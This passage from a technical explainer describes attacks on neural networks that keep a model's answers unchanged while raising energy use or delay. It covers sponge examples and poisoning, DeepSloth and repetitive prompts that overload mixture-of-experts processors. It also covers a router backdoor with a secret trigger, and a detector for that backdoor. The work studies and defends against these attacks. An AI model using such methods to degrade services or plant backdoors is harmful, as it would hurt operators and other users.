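# Why testing a model's outputs can miss attacks on how it computes

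## What does a robustness test of outputs check, and what can it not see?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input. Research on it grew out of image recognition, where researchers found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, reports more than 3,000 papers on the subject. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

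Most of these tests compare a model's answers before and after the alteration. Such a test is an output-level evaluation, meaning its score depends only on the model's answers. An output-preserving attack causes damage while keeping those answers the same or nearly the same. The damage may be a higher computing bill, a false level of confidence, a broken explanation, or a model that a much smaller disturbance would now cause to give a bad answer.

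### From text to an answer

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a 12-word German sentence that splits into 27 tokens. In their English example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software around the model either draws a token according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The answer is the text added as this loop repeats.

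Between the tokens and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. At each layer the network holds a list of numbers for every token position, the hidden state, and each layer adds something to the list it receives from the layer below. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the computation in two formulas, which in simplified notation are:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ)

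p(next token) = softmax( W · norm( h(L) ) )

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state at layer ℓ, and L is the last layer. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term transforms the hidden state at a single position. The norm step rescales the final hidden state, the matrix W turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

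*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. That makes 131,072 numbers for each token, while a person reading the answer sees a single word or part of a word.

### The two usual scores

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still answered correctly under the worst allowed change to each input. For n test inputs x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ, a classifier f and a set Δ of allowed changes:

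robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ, where rᵢ = 1 if f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ, and rᵢ = 0 otherwise

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, one of the leaderboard's rules lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps out of 255. Nobody can try every such change, so testers run attacks. An attack may miss a harmful change, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. All four look for a changed picture that the model labels wrongly.

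In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 models from the leaderboard and observed that papers in this field typically report two numbers, accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy under attack. These averaged 87.49% and 53.44% for the 98 models in the largest track. Bunzel asks for a third number, the gap between a defended model's clean accuracy and that of an ordinary undefended model. This would help people decide whether a defence is worth the loss in clean accuracy, but it is also calculated entirely from the models' answers.

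Language models write free text, so there is often no single correct label to compare with. Safety testers therefore use the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the output the attacker wanted. In the setup that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe, the simplest version is:

attack success rate = (1/n) · Σ J( M(τ(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ )

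Pᵢ is a harmful request, τ is the attacker's rewriting of it, and M is the model. J is a judge, either a person or a program, that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge receives only the original request and the response.

This number is less reliable than it looks, even for its intended purpose, partly because it depends on how many tries count as one attempt. A request that succeeds in 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and its rival had one; the reported success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively. Small samples also make the number imprecise. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that the usual test sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. With 75 successes in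 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

### What one benchmark keeps and discards

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), from Meta's research laboratory, shows how much a well-made test of a model's outputs leaves out. It takes existing benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and changes the wording of each question without changing its correct answer, by adding typos, splitting words, padding the prompt with quotation marks or paraphrasing the text. To check that the riskiest changes preserved the meaning, the researchers had a language model judge 2,400 altered questions, and it found five that had lost crucial information.

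In the multiple-choice runs, the model may reason freely before it answers, within a limit of 32,768 tokens. It must put its chosen letter inside a tag. A filter extracts the letter, and the scoring code compares it with the correct one and stores a single bit, Yᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the answer to question i under alteration j was right and 0 if wrong.

All the main scores come from this table of ones and zeros. Romanou and colleagues split its variance into two parts, one from some questions being consistently harder and the other from answers to the same question changing from right to wrong when the wording changes. The second part makes up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models they tested. The method also works for finding models that lose accuracy when the wording is messy. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78.64% to 72.15% when the questions contained runs of extra spaces,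 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning fell from 73.97% to 64.65% when they contained typos.

The stored bit records only whether the model chose the right letter. It omits the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, the length of the reasoning, the time it took, any hidden state, and which wrong letter the model chose if it made a mistake. If a typo stretched the reasoning from 300 tokens to 30,000 and the model still chose the right letter, the table entry would be 1 with or without the typo.

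Romanou and colleagues explicitly define sameness of meaning by the expected answer, "as opposed to its internal processes or representations", because, they argue, a person who makes a typo still wants the same answer. In a side analysis, they also had a second model grade the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5, and found that the alterations made the reasoning worse. The brittleness score does not include this finding.

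### The general form of an output-preserving attack

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the ordinary robustness problem as a search for the largest change in output:

maximise d( f(x), f(x′) ) over all x′ in C(x)

C(x) is the set of permitted alterations of the input x, and d is some measure of distance between two outputs. An output-preserving attack uses the same ingredients in different places. The distance moves from the goal to the constraint, and a measure of damage D takes over as the goal:

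maximise D(x′) over all x′ in C(x), subject to d( f(x), f(x′) ) ≤ ε

D might be seconds of computing time or the error in a confidence estimate. The bound ε is the amount of visible change the attacker will tolerate. If the attacker alters the model but not the input, the constraint compares f(x) with f′(x), the output of the altered model, over the inputs a tester is likely to try.

When ε = 0 and "output" means the answer, every test question receives the same answer with and without the attack. The score is therefore also the same if it is computed only from the answers and things the attack does not touch, such as the correct labels and the original requests. This applies to accuracy, a judge's verdicts, Brittlebench's variance calculation and any other formula, because the answers contain no record of the damage. If the software draws tokens at random, two runs can still differ by chance,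 but the expected scores are equal. AutoAttack would also miss the damage, because it looks for a wrong label and would pass over an altered picture that tripled the computing time but kept the right label.

When ε is small but positive, the score can change only slightly. If at most 2% of the answers change, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. On a set of 150 prompts, Beyer and colleagues' interval extends about eight points to either side, so a two-point shift would fall well within it. Changes can also cancel out. If an attack turns five right answers out of a hundred into wrong ones and five wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same although a tenth of the answers have changed. Equal accuracy is thus weak evidence that the outputs were preserved, and a tester has to compare the answers question by question to find out.

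A bound on probabilities needs the same care, because a small shift in the probabilities can change the text a lot. In the textbook example, "all" leads "the" by 0.11. If the software always takes the likeliest token, an attack must move at least 0.055 of the probability from one to the other before the choice can change. If the software instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities, an attack that shifts only 1% of the probability at each token can, over a 200-token answer, create up to an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that the text differs somewhere from what the model would otherwise have written, even if both runs share their random draws as far as possible.

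A published attack shows how loose the bound can be. In *Mistletoe*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) slow down speculative decoding, a technique that uses a small second model to speed up text generation. Their objective has the constrained form given above. They measure the change in the main model's probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. They allow an average divergence of up to 5, 7 or 15, depending on the task. If the clean model is almost certain of a token, a divergence of 5 in natural-logarithm units means that the token's probability has dropped to about 0.7%. In one test, the speed-up fell from 5.47 times to 1.83 times, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is, rose from 2.5 to 49.2. Sun and colleagues describe the output quality as preserved, which is hard to reconcile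 with a twentyfold rise in perplexity.

### "Output" is a choice

Two programs look up a name in an alphabetical list of a million names. One checks each entry from the top. The other checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. Both return the same entry, but the first may need a million comparisons and the second never needs more than 20. A test that checks only the returned entry will rate them equal. It will also miss a customer who sends the first program only names from the end of the list, forcing it to make nearly a million comparisons each time.

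Whether an attack on a language model preserves the output depends in the same way on where the tester looks.

| Level | What the tester records | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The final text, or the option chosen | Ability to send inputs and read outputs |
| Full probabilities | The probability of every possible next token | An interface that reports them, or the model's weights |
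| Resources | Time, number of tokens, energy | A clock and a token count; for energy, meters on the machines |
| Hidden states | The lists of numbers at each layer | The model's weights and the means to run them |

An attack that can't be detected from a model's answers may be detectable from its probabilities or its response time. An attacker can spoil a model's calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right, without changing any of its answers. The attack keeps the same option in first place on every question and changes only how far ahead its probability is. A successful attack on speculative decoding could in principle leave even the probabilities unchanged, but measuring the response time would still reveal it.

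Hidden states are the hardest case for an output test. The last hidden state determines the probabilities, and these determine which answers are likely, so two models that match internally must also match in their outputs. But models with the same outputs can have different hidden states, as the two formulas for the hidden state show. Doubling every number in the final hidden state doesn't change the probabilities, because the norm step removes the doubling. Earlier layers can differ in more ways, because each layer adds to a running total and different contributions can have the same sum. Many of these differences are harmless. They matter when one of two models with matching answers is much closer to giving a harmful answer, so that a smaller push on its hidden states is enough to produce it. The audit gap is the difference between the safety that observation alone certifies and the weakness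 that such a push reveals.

### Where the attacker acts, and with what access

White-box access lets an attacker read and change a model's weights and hidden states, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Schwinn and colleagues also list grey-box access, where the attacker has partial knowledge, and "no-box" access, where the attacker cannot even query the system. Robustness researchers usually assume a white-box attacker because this allows the strongest attacks and gives the most accurate estimate of a defence's robustness. The assumption also follows an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

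An attack on inputs needs the least access to carry out, because anyone who can send a prompt can attempt it. Preparing the prompt may take more access. Sun and colleagues used white-box access to find the text they append to a question, but they only had to submit that text to carry out the attack. Text they prepared against one design of speculative decoding also slowed four others, so the attacker need not know exactly which design the victim runs. An input attack does not alter the model's weights because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes only the numbers inside the network while it runs.

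A model's weights can be attacked before release by the developer, by anyone who modifies an open model and republishes it, or by anyone who slips examples into the training data. The attacker need not do anything more after that. When a prompt has been altered, a tester can run the clean version through the same model and compare the results. But someone who downloads an altered model may have no clean copy of it, and then cannot calculate the distance between f(x) and f′(x) at any level.

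The serving system is the software and hardware that run the model for its users, including the queue of requests, the stored results of earlier computation and any helper model. To change it, an attacker needs an operator's access or a successful break-in. A customer with ordinary black-box access can sometimes interfere with it by sending work that delays everyone else on the same machines. These attacks leave the weights and the victim's prompts unchanged, so a laboratory that tests the released weights on its own computers never runs the component under attack.

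## How can an attack make a network work harder, or wait longer, for the same answer?

A network can use very different amounts of time and energy on two inputs of the same size. Hardware and software do less work when an input allows it, and their designers usually tune them for the average case. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, call the difference between the average input and the most demanding one the energy gap. An attacker can search for inputs that take much more time or energy than average, or alter a model so that ordinary inputs do too.

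*Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 published attacks of this kind, most of which disable one particular way of saving work or time. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, some networks stop early on easy inputs, and large language models often spread their work over several processors. Attackers can disable these methods, as well as speculative decoding.

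### Skipping zeros

Many networks pass each neuron's result through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer multiplies these results, called activations, by its weights. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the answer, so some specialised chips skip these multiplications. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which 44% of a network's operations were multiplications by zero, and a chip that skipped them halved the energy used. The chip saves less energy when an input produces fewer zeros.

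Shumailov and colleagues named such costly inputs sponge examples. With white-box access to an image classifier, they searched for a picture x that solves:

maximise Σ ‖a(ℓ)‖₂ over all pictures x

Here a(ℓ) is the vector of activations at layer ℓ, and ‖·‖₂ is its Euclidean length. For text, the attack uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from a pool of random strings, measures the energy or time the network uses on each one, keeps the tenth that use the most, and recombines and mutates these to form the next pool. A black-box attacker can run the same search by timing the responses.

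The largest increases came from language models. In one English-to-German translation test with 15-character inputs, a graphics processor used 8.6 joules on natural text and 239 joules on sponge examples, about 28 times as much. In a task where the model only had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, inputs of the same length raised the energy by just 11%. The difference comes mainly from length. Odd strings of letters split into more tokens than ordinary words do, and the translation model also wrote much longer outputs. On Microsoft's Azure translation service, 50-character inputs raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and the service returned thousands of characters. (Attacks on reasoning models use the same link between length and cost, but the extra text is in the reasoning and not in the answer.)

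The original paper on sponge examples does not support the claim that they keep the model's prediction the same, though later papers sometimes describe them this way, including *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026). Neither of the original paper's search methods includes a term for the model's answer, and the genetic search begins with random inputs, so it has no original input whose answer it could preserve. In the translation tests, much of the damage came from the output itself. Sponge examples show that an attack can make a model use more energy or time, but they are not output-preserving attacks.

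The effect was weaker on image classifiers, whose output is a single label and cannot grow, and it took little skill to achieve. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) tested simpler ways of finding pictures that make a network work harder, including picking the worst cases from an existing photo collection. The resulting pictures left as few zeros in the network's activations as the earlier sponge examples, or fewer, and took a fraction of the computing time to find.

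### Training a model to leave fewer zeros

Cinà and colleagues moved the attack from the input to the model and called it sponge poisoning. In their scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train an image classifier, then checks its accuracy on private test pictures. A dishonest company trains the weights with this objective:

minimise Σ loss(x, y) − λ · Σ E(x)

The first sum is the ordinary training error over all pictures x with labels y. The second runs over a small part of the training set and rewards energy use, and λ sets the balance between them. E approximates the number of activations that are not zero:

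E(x) = Σ a² / (a² + σ), summed over all activations a

With σ = 0.01, an activation of 0 adds nothing to E, an activation of 1 adds 0.99, and an activation of 10 adds hardly more than that. Training therefore raises E by activating inactive neurons, not by making active ones larger. Shumailov and colleagues maximised vector length, which also grows when active neurons get larger. When Cinà and colleagues used vector length to train a classifier of celebrity faces, simulated energy use fell by about a quarter and accuracy dropped from 77.1% to 18.9%.

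Accuracy held up with the better measure. The energy ratio in the table is the energy a zero-skipping chip uses divided by the energy it would use without skipping, so a ratio of 1 means skipping no longer saves energy. ResNet18 and VGG16 are standard network designs. The attacker controlled 15% of the training updates.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned |
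|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects (CIFAR-10) | ResNet18 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.749 → 0.922 |
| Small objects (CIFAR-10) | VGG16 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.689 → 0.894 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet18 | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.767 → 0.967 |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.708 → 0.956 |
| Celebrity faces | ResNet18 | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.673 → 0.978 |
| Celebrity faces | VGG16 | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.627 → 0.984 |

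An attack on this saving can at most remove it. For VGG16 on faces, that limits the attack to 1/0.627, or 1.59 times the energy used without the attack, and it reached 1.57 times. These figures come from a simulator of such a chip, not from a power meter. Hardware that performs every multiplication doesn't have this saving, so it isn't exposed to this attack.

The accuracy figures are good evidence that the customer's check would pass, but weaker evidence that the answers stayed the same. In the last row, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, so at least 2.6% of the answers must differ.

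An energy limit would help the customer only a little. Clean models' ratios range from 0.627 to 0.767, so a normal value is hard to know in advance, and the attacker can lower λ to stay under a known limit. Cinà and colleagues tried to repair poisoned models by training them further with the sign of the energy term reversed. For VGG16 on faces, this lowered the ratio from 0.984 to 0.555, below the clean model's, and reduced accuracy by one point. On traffic signs, the ratio fell only from 0.956 to 0.912, and accuracy dropped by nearly three points. Full repair took about as much computing as training a new model.

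### Spiking networks

In a spiking neural network, neurons send each other brief on-off signals, called spikes, over a series of time steps. On chips built for such networks, each spike causes one operation for every connection leaving the neuron, and a silent neuron uses almost no energy. Energy use therefore closely follows the number of spikes. This makes these networks attractive for battery-powered sensors, but it also means an attacker can increase energy use by making neurons spike more often.

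Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three of them with white-box access. The first term of their objective pushes every neuron to fire at every time step. The second rewards spikes for the class the network predicted on the clean input, and the third discourages large changes to the input. They searched for a separate attack on each input, and also built one fixed mask per task that flips the same positions in every recording.

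| Task | Tailored attack: operations | Tailored attack: predictions kept | Fixed mask: operations | Fixed mask: predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written digits, event camera | 1.50× | 99.5% | 1.19× | 91% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61× | 99.9% | 1.24× | 73% |
| Hand gestures, event camera | 2.60× | 98.5% | 1.09× | 89% |

The tailored attack nearly meets the definition of an output-preserving attack. The researchers tested this the right way, by comparing predictions one by one, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. But the search took about four minutes per gesture on a data-centre processor, and each gesture lasts 1.45 seconds, so the attack is too slow to run live between a camera and its network.

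The fixed mask needs no computing during use, but it changes many more answers. Its objective has no term for preserving the prediction, because the right class differs between recordings and the corrections would cancel out. On spoken digits, 27% of the predictions changed while accuracy dropped by 10.35 points, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed well over half of the change.

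Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated energy by multiplying the number of operations by a published figure for Intel's Loihi chip. For gestures, the estimate is 9.0 millijoules per clean recording and 22.2 under the tailored attack. It leaves out the energy the chip uses when neurons are silent, so the true ratio between the two would probably be smaller.

### Leaving early

Image classifiers can often classify an easy picture long before the last layer. A multi-exit network uses this by attaching small extra classifiers, called exits, to its inner layers. Each exit gives a probability for every class. If the highest probability passes a threshold, the network returns that class and skips the remaining layers. Some designs instead stop when the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is low.

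In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) measured the saving from early exits with a score called efficacy, which is close to 1 if nearly all pictures leave at the first exits and 0 if none leaves early. They found that ordinary attacks, which are designed to cause a wrong label, do not reduce efficacy much and often raise it. One such attack cut a VGG16 network's accuracy to 10% and raised its efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85, because the network was now wrong with high confidence and stopped even sooner.

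Their own attack, DeepSloth, aims at the confidence of every exit:

minimise Σ cross-entropy( u, Fᵢ(x + v) ) over all small changes v

Fᵢ(x + v) is the set of class probabilities at exit i for the altered picture. The target u gives every class the same probability, 10% each if there are ten classes. Cross-entropy is smallest when Fᵢ(x + v) equals u. An exit with nearly equal probabilities never passes its threshold, so the picture continues to the next exit and eventually through the whole network. The attack may change each colour value by at most 3% of its range, about the same limit as in the standard tests of robust accuracy.

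| VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 | Efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.77 | 88% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% |
| DeepSloth, variant that keeps answers right | 0.02 | 81% |
| One fixed DeepSloth change for all pictures | 0.62 | 65% |
| Network trained on attacked pictures, no attack | 0.61 | 72% |
| The same trained network under DeepSloth | 0.33 | 70% |

Standard DeepSloth does not preserve predictions. It reduces accuracy to 13%, barely better than guessing among ten classes, so an accuracy test would catch it immediately. When all classes have nearly the same probability, tiny differences decide which one ranks first, and the attack's objective does not favour the correct one. Hong and colleagues therefore built a variant whose target puts the correct label slightly ahead. This variant removes almost all of the saving and lowers accuracy by seven points. The result covers one network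 on one image dataset, but it shows that a large slowdown doesn't require a large loss of accuracy.

The last two rows of the table concern adversarial training, a common defence in which a network learns from attacked pictures. Hong and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an ordinary label-changing attack. DeepSloth changed its accuracy by no more than two points but still cut its efficacy by almost half. Even the standard attack nearly preserves this network's accuracy, so someone who checked only the outputs would conclude that the defence works. Training on DeepSloth pictures instead gave an efficacy of 0.44 under attack, but left the network more vulnerable to some ordinary attacks.

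The delay from a lost exit depends on where the layers run. In one test, Hong and colleagues assumed that a different multi-exit network ran its first part on a small device and the rest in a data centre, with each round trip taking about 11 milliseconds. Normally the device would send 5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures to the data centre, for an average delay of 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it would send 96%, and the average would rise to about 11 milliseconds. For harder pictures, 67% of which already needed the data centre, the average would rise from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds. Preparing each altered picture took the attacker about 2 milliseconds. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list a later attack, from 2023, that uses the same approach on language models with early exits.

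### Experts and the processors that hold them

An attack can also slow a model without adding work, by concentrating too much of the existing work in one place. Mixture-of-experts models are vulnerable to this because a layer's feed-forward part consists of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The open model Mixtral has eight experts at each of its 32 layers and uses two per token, so it processes each token with only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters.

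The router is a small matrix, R. For a token with hidden state h, it computes a probability for each expert e:

p(e) = softmax( R · h )ₑ

Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and ignores the others. The layer then rescales the k probabilities so that they add up to one and uses them as weights w(e) in a sum:

output = Σ w(e) · expertₑ(h), over the k chosen experts

If k = 2 and the top two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the weights are 0.625 and 0.375. The router chooses experts based only on the token's hidden state, with no information about how busy any expert is.

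All the experts together may be too large for one processor, so operators commonly spread them over several, an arrangement called expert parallelism. With Mixtral on four processors, the usual order puts experts 0 and 1 on the first, 2 and 3 on the second, and so on. At every layer, the processors send each token's hidden state to wherever its experts are, run the experts, and send the results back. They all have to finish this exchange before the next layer can start. The time for one layer is therefore roughly:

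time = s + c · max( n₁, n₂, …, n_K )

Here nᵣ is the number of token-to-expert assignments on processor r, c is the time one assignment takes, and s is the time for everything else. The formula uses the maximum because the other processors have to wait for the busiest one.

Suppose four processors share a batch of 4,000 tokens. Each token goes to two experts, which makes 8,000 assignments, and each processor handles 1,000 assignments per millisecond. If the assignments are split evenly, each processor receives 2,000 and finishes in 2 milliseconds. If one processor receives 95% of them, it has 7,600 and needs 7.6 milliseconds. The other three share the remaining 400, finish in about 0.13 milliseconds and then wait. The expert work takes 3.8 times as long, although the number of assignments is the same.

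Developers try to prevent this imbalance by training the router with a penalty for using experts unequally. But the penalty is averaged over large amounts of ordinary text, and serving software normally doesn't enforce the balance on a particular batch.

### Hostile prompts on a clean model

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepetitionCurse*, cause crowding through prompts alone. Tokens with nearly the same hidden state go to the same experts, so the ideal hostile prompt makes the hidden states at every layer as similar as possible:

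minimise Σ (average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean), summed over layers

Solving this exactly would require white-box access, but Huang and colleagues found that highly repetitive text has much the same effect on many models. An attacker can send such text without knowing anything about the system.

They also derived the worst possible imbalance. With K processors, m experts on each and k experts per token, the busiest processor can receive at most this multiple of its fair share:

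min(k, m) / (k / K)

For Mixtral on four processors, this is 2 / (2/4) = 4. On eight processors, with one expert on each, it is 1 / (2/8), which is also 4. Real attacks fall short of this because the attacker cannot choose which experts get overloaded. If the two overloaded experts are on different processors, those processors share the load.

The researchers measured how long the experts' computation took and the time to first token, which is how long a user waits before any text appears. The table shows the slowdown when every prompt in a batch is hostile.

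| Model | Processors | Expert computation | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 1.93× | 1.75× |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2.68× | 2.48× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 1.89× | 1.22× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 3.22× | 2.15× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 1.35× | 1.22× |

The attacker does not care how the model answers the hostile prompts, so there is little point in checking whether those answers stay the same. The victims are other customers whose requests share a batch with the attacker's or queue behind that batch. With Mixtral on eight processors and half the prompts hostile, everyone in the batch waited 1.61 times as long. The victims' answers should not change, since their prompts and the model's weights are the same as before. A test of the model's answers would have no reason to include the attacker's prompts.

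Huang and colleagues also sent hostile prompts to eight commercial services at a low rate. Allowing for random variation, the services took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to produce a first token as they did for normal prompts of the same length. Crowded experts may not fully explain the delay. Kimi-Linear showed the largest effect, with its average wait rising from 2.1 to 14.6 seconds, but the same model slowed by at most 1.63 times on the researchers' own machines. The researchers could not see what hardware or software the companies used.

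Rearranging experts across processors gives partial protection. In a simulation, Huang and colleagues identified the experts that handle repetitive text most often and placed them on different processors. This lowered their measure of crowding by 36.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 processors. It did not help Llama-4-Scout, which uses only one expert per token, because a single overloaded expert overloads whichever processor holds it.

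### A router altered before release

*Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Load Hijack, an attack in which a dishonest publisher takes a clean mixture-of-experts model, changes only the router weights, and releases the result. The router spreads ordinary prompts across processors as before. When a prompt begins with a secret trigger, the router sends nearly all of the prompt's tokens to experts on one chosen processor. After release, the attacker needs only black-box access to send prompts that contain the trigger.

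The attacker wants the router to give the target experts a high average probability when the trigger is added to an input, but to route the same input almost as the clean router would when the trigger is absent. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the high probability on Mixtral, the router sent all assignments to the target experts with or without the trigger. Adding the standard balancing penalty made no difference. They succeeded by training in three stages. The first steered ordinary text away from the target experts, the second rewarded a gap in the target experts' probability between triggered and ordinary text, and the third pulled ordinary routing back towards the clean router's probabilities.

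The researchers tested three models on four collections of text. With the trigger, the target experts received 92.3% to 95.6% of assignments. On ordinary text, their share stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the clean model's. For Mixtral, the share was 24.5% in the clean model. In the altered model, it was 23.4% on ordinary text and 94.5% with the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues then served the altered Mixtral on four graphics processors. Under triggered traffic, the tail time to first token (the wait that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed) was 43% longer than under ordinary traffic. Throughput, the work completed per second, fell by 14%.

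The effect on outputs varies between models. Each cell below gives results for the clean model, the altered model without the trigger, and the altered model with the trigger, in that order. Lower perplexity is better. C4 is a collection of web text, and HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Perplexity on C4 | HellaSwag accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
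| Mixtral | 9.10 / 12.20 / 13.10 | 73.8% / 73.4% / 73.6% | 70.1% / 69.7% / 70.3% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 12.74 / 15.22 / 18.68 | 67.3% / 63.4% / 59.7% | 51.8% / 48.0% / 44.3% |
| OLMoE | 18.92 / 19.42 / 19.10 | 67.9% / 66.5% / 66.1% | 58.1% / 56.9% / 56.4% |

Zhang and colleagues stress that Mixtral stayed within 0.4 points of its clean benchmark scores and OLMoE within 1.8. Qwen, however, lost nearly four points on both benchmarks on ordinary inputs, and about 7.5 with the trigger. Mixtral's benchmark scores also understate the damage. Even without the trigger, when the attack is supposed to be invisible, its perplexity on ordinary web text rose by 34%, which means that the altered model typically gives the actual next token about a quarter less probability than the clean one does. A buyer who has the clean model could find this difference with a basic perplexity test, but someone who checks only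 Mixtral's multiple-choice accuracy would probably miss it.

### Why the delay is smaller than the imbalance

In the Mixtral test, the trigger gave the victim processor an estimated 49 times as much expert work as the processors it was compared with, but the tail delay grew by only 43%. This is partly because waiting time depends on how the busiest processor's load compares with the busiest load in normal operation. That ratio is about 3.6, close to the 3.8 in the worked example. The 49-fold ratio is much larger because the other processors had almost nothing to do.

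The remaining gap, between 3.6 and 1.43, has to do with everything else a model does before its first token appears. It must also compute attention, move data between processors and wait in a queue, and crowding the experts does not multiply the time for all of these. If a fraction f of the normal waiting time grows in proportion to the busiest processor's load and the rest stays fixed, then:

slowdown = (1 − f) + f · 3.6

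A slowdown of 1.43 gives f ≈ 0.17. This is a rough estimate, because the measured slowdown is for the slowest requests and includes queueing, but other measurements are consistent with it. The comparison processor lost nearly all of its expert work under triggered traffic, yet its arithmetic units were still active 31.4% of the time, down from 45.2%, so most of that activity must have had another cause. The victim's units rose from 45.7% to only 50.4%, so it still had spare capacity.

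Huang and colleagues found the same dilution, though its degree varied by model. On eight processors, expert computation in Qwen3-30B-A3B took 1.89 times as long, while the first token took 1.22 times as long to arrive. The two figures were much closer for Mixtral. Counting assignments can therefore reveal crowding, but measuring the resulting delay requires timing the running system.

### Catching it by counting

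Zhang and colleagues built a detector that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target. It counts the assignments on each processor over blocks of 24 prompts and computes:

skew = K · (share of the busiest processor)

Perfect balance gives 1, and the highest possible value with four processors is 4. The detector raises an alarm above 1.3, when one processor has more than 32.5% of the assignments. Ordinary traffic scored 1.04 and fully triggered traffic 3.78, so the two are easy to tell apart.

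An attacker can hide by sending fewer triggered prompts. The detector missed them when they made up 10% of the traffic, with a skew of 1.21, but caught them at 20%. In the shares reported for Mixtral, the victim processor gets 23.4% of the assignments from ordinary prompts and 94.5% from triggered ones, so its share reaches the detector's threshold of 32.5% when about 13% of the prompts carry the trigger. If all prompts were the same length, three triggered prompts in a block of 24 would pass and four would not. However, the slowdown of 1.43 times was measured on fully triggered traffic, and an attacker who stays below the threshold should cause much less delay. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but risk false alarms when ordinary users happen to send similar prompts.

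After an alarm, the operator can retrain the router on ordinary text with the balancing penalty. For Mixtral, this took 2.8 hours and cut the triggered share from 94.5% to 24.3% without knowledge of the trigger. Perplexity on ordinary text improved only from 12.20 to 11.15, still well above the clean model's 9.10.

Load Hijack also requires the attacker to know which experts share a processor. Huang and colleagues note that two widely used serving programs place experts in numerical order by default, so an attacker facing that default would only have to guess the number of processors. But some operators rearrange experts based on recent load while the system runs, and Zhang and colleagues exclude such systems from their claims. If an operator of the altered Mixtral moved one of the two target experts to a different processor, each of those experts would carry about 47% of the triggered assignments,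 and the busiest processor would have 1.9 times its fair share instead of 3.8.

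## How can an attack slow text generation without changing the text?

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. When it serves a single user, the processor spends much of each run waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. Speculative decoding uses this idle capacity to check several guessed tokens at once. Like early exits and expert routing, it saves time on ordinary inputs, and an attacker can look for inputs where it saves much less.

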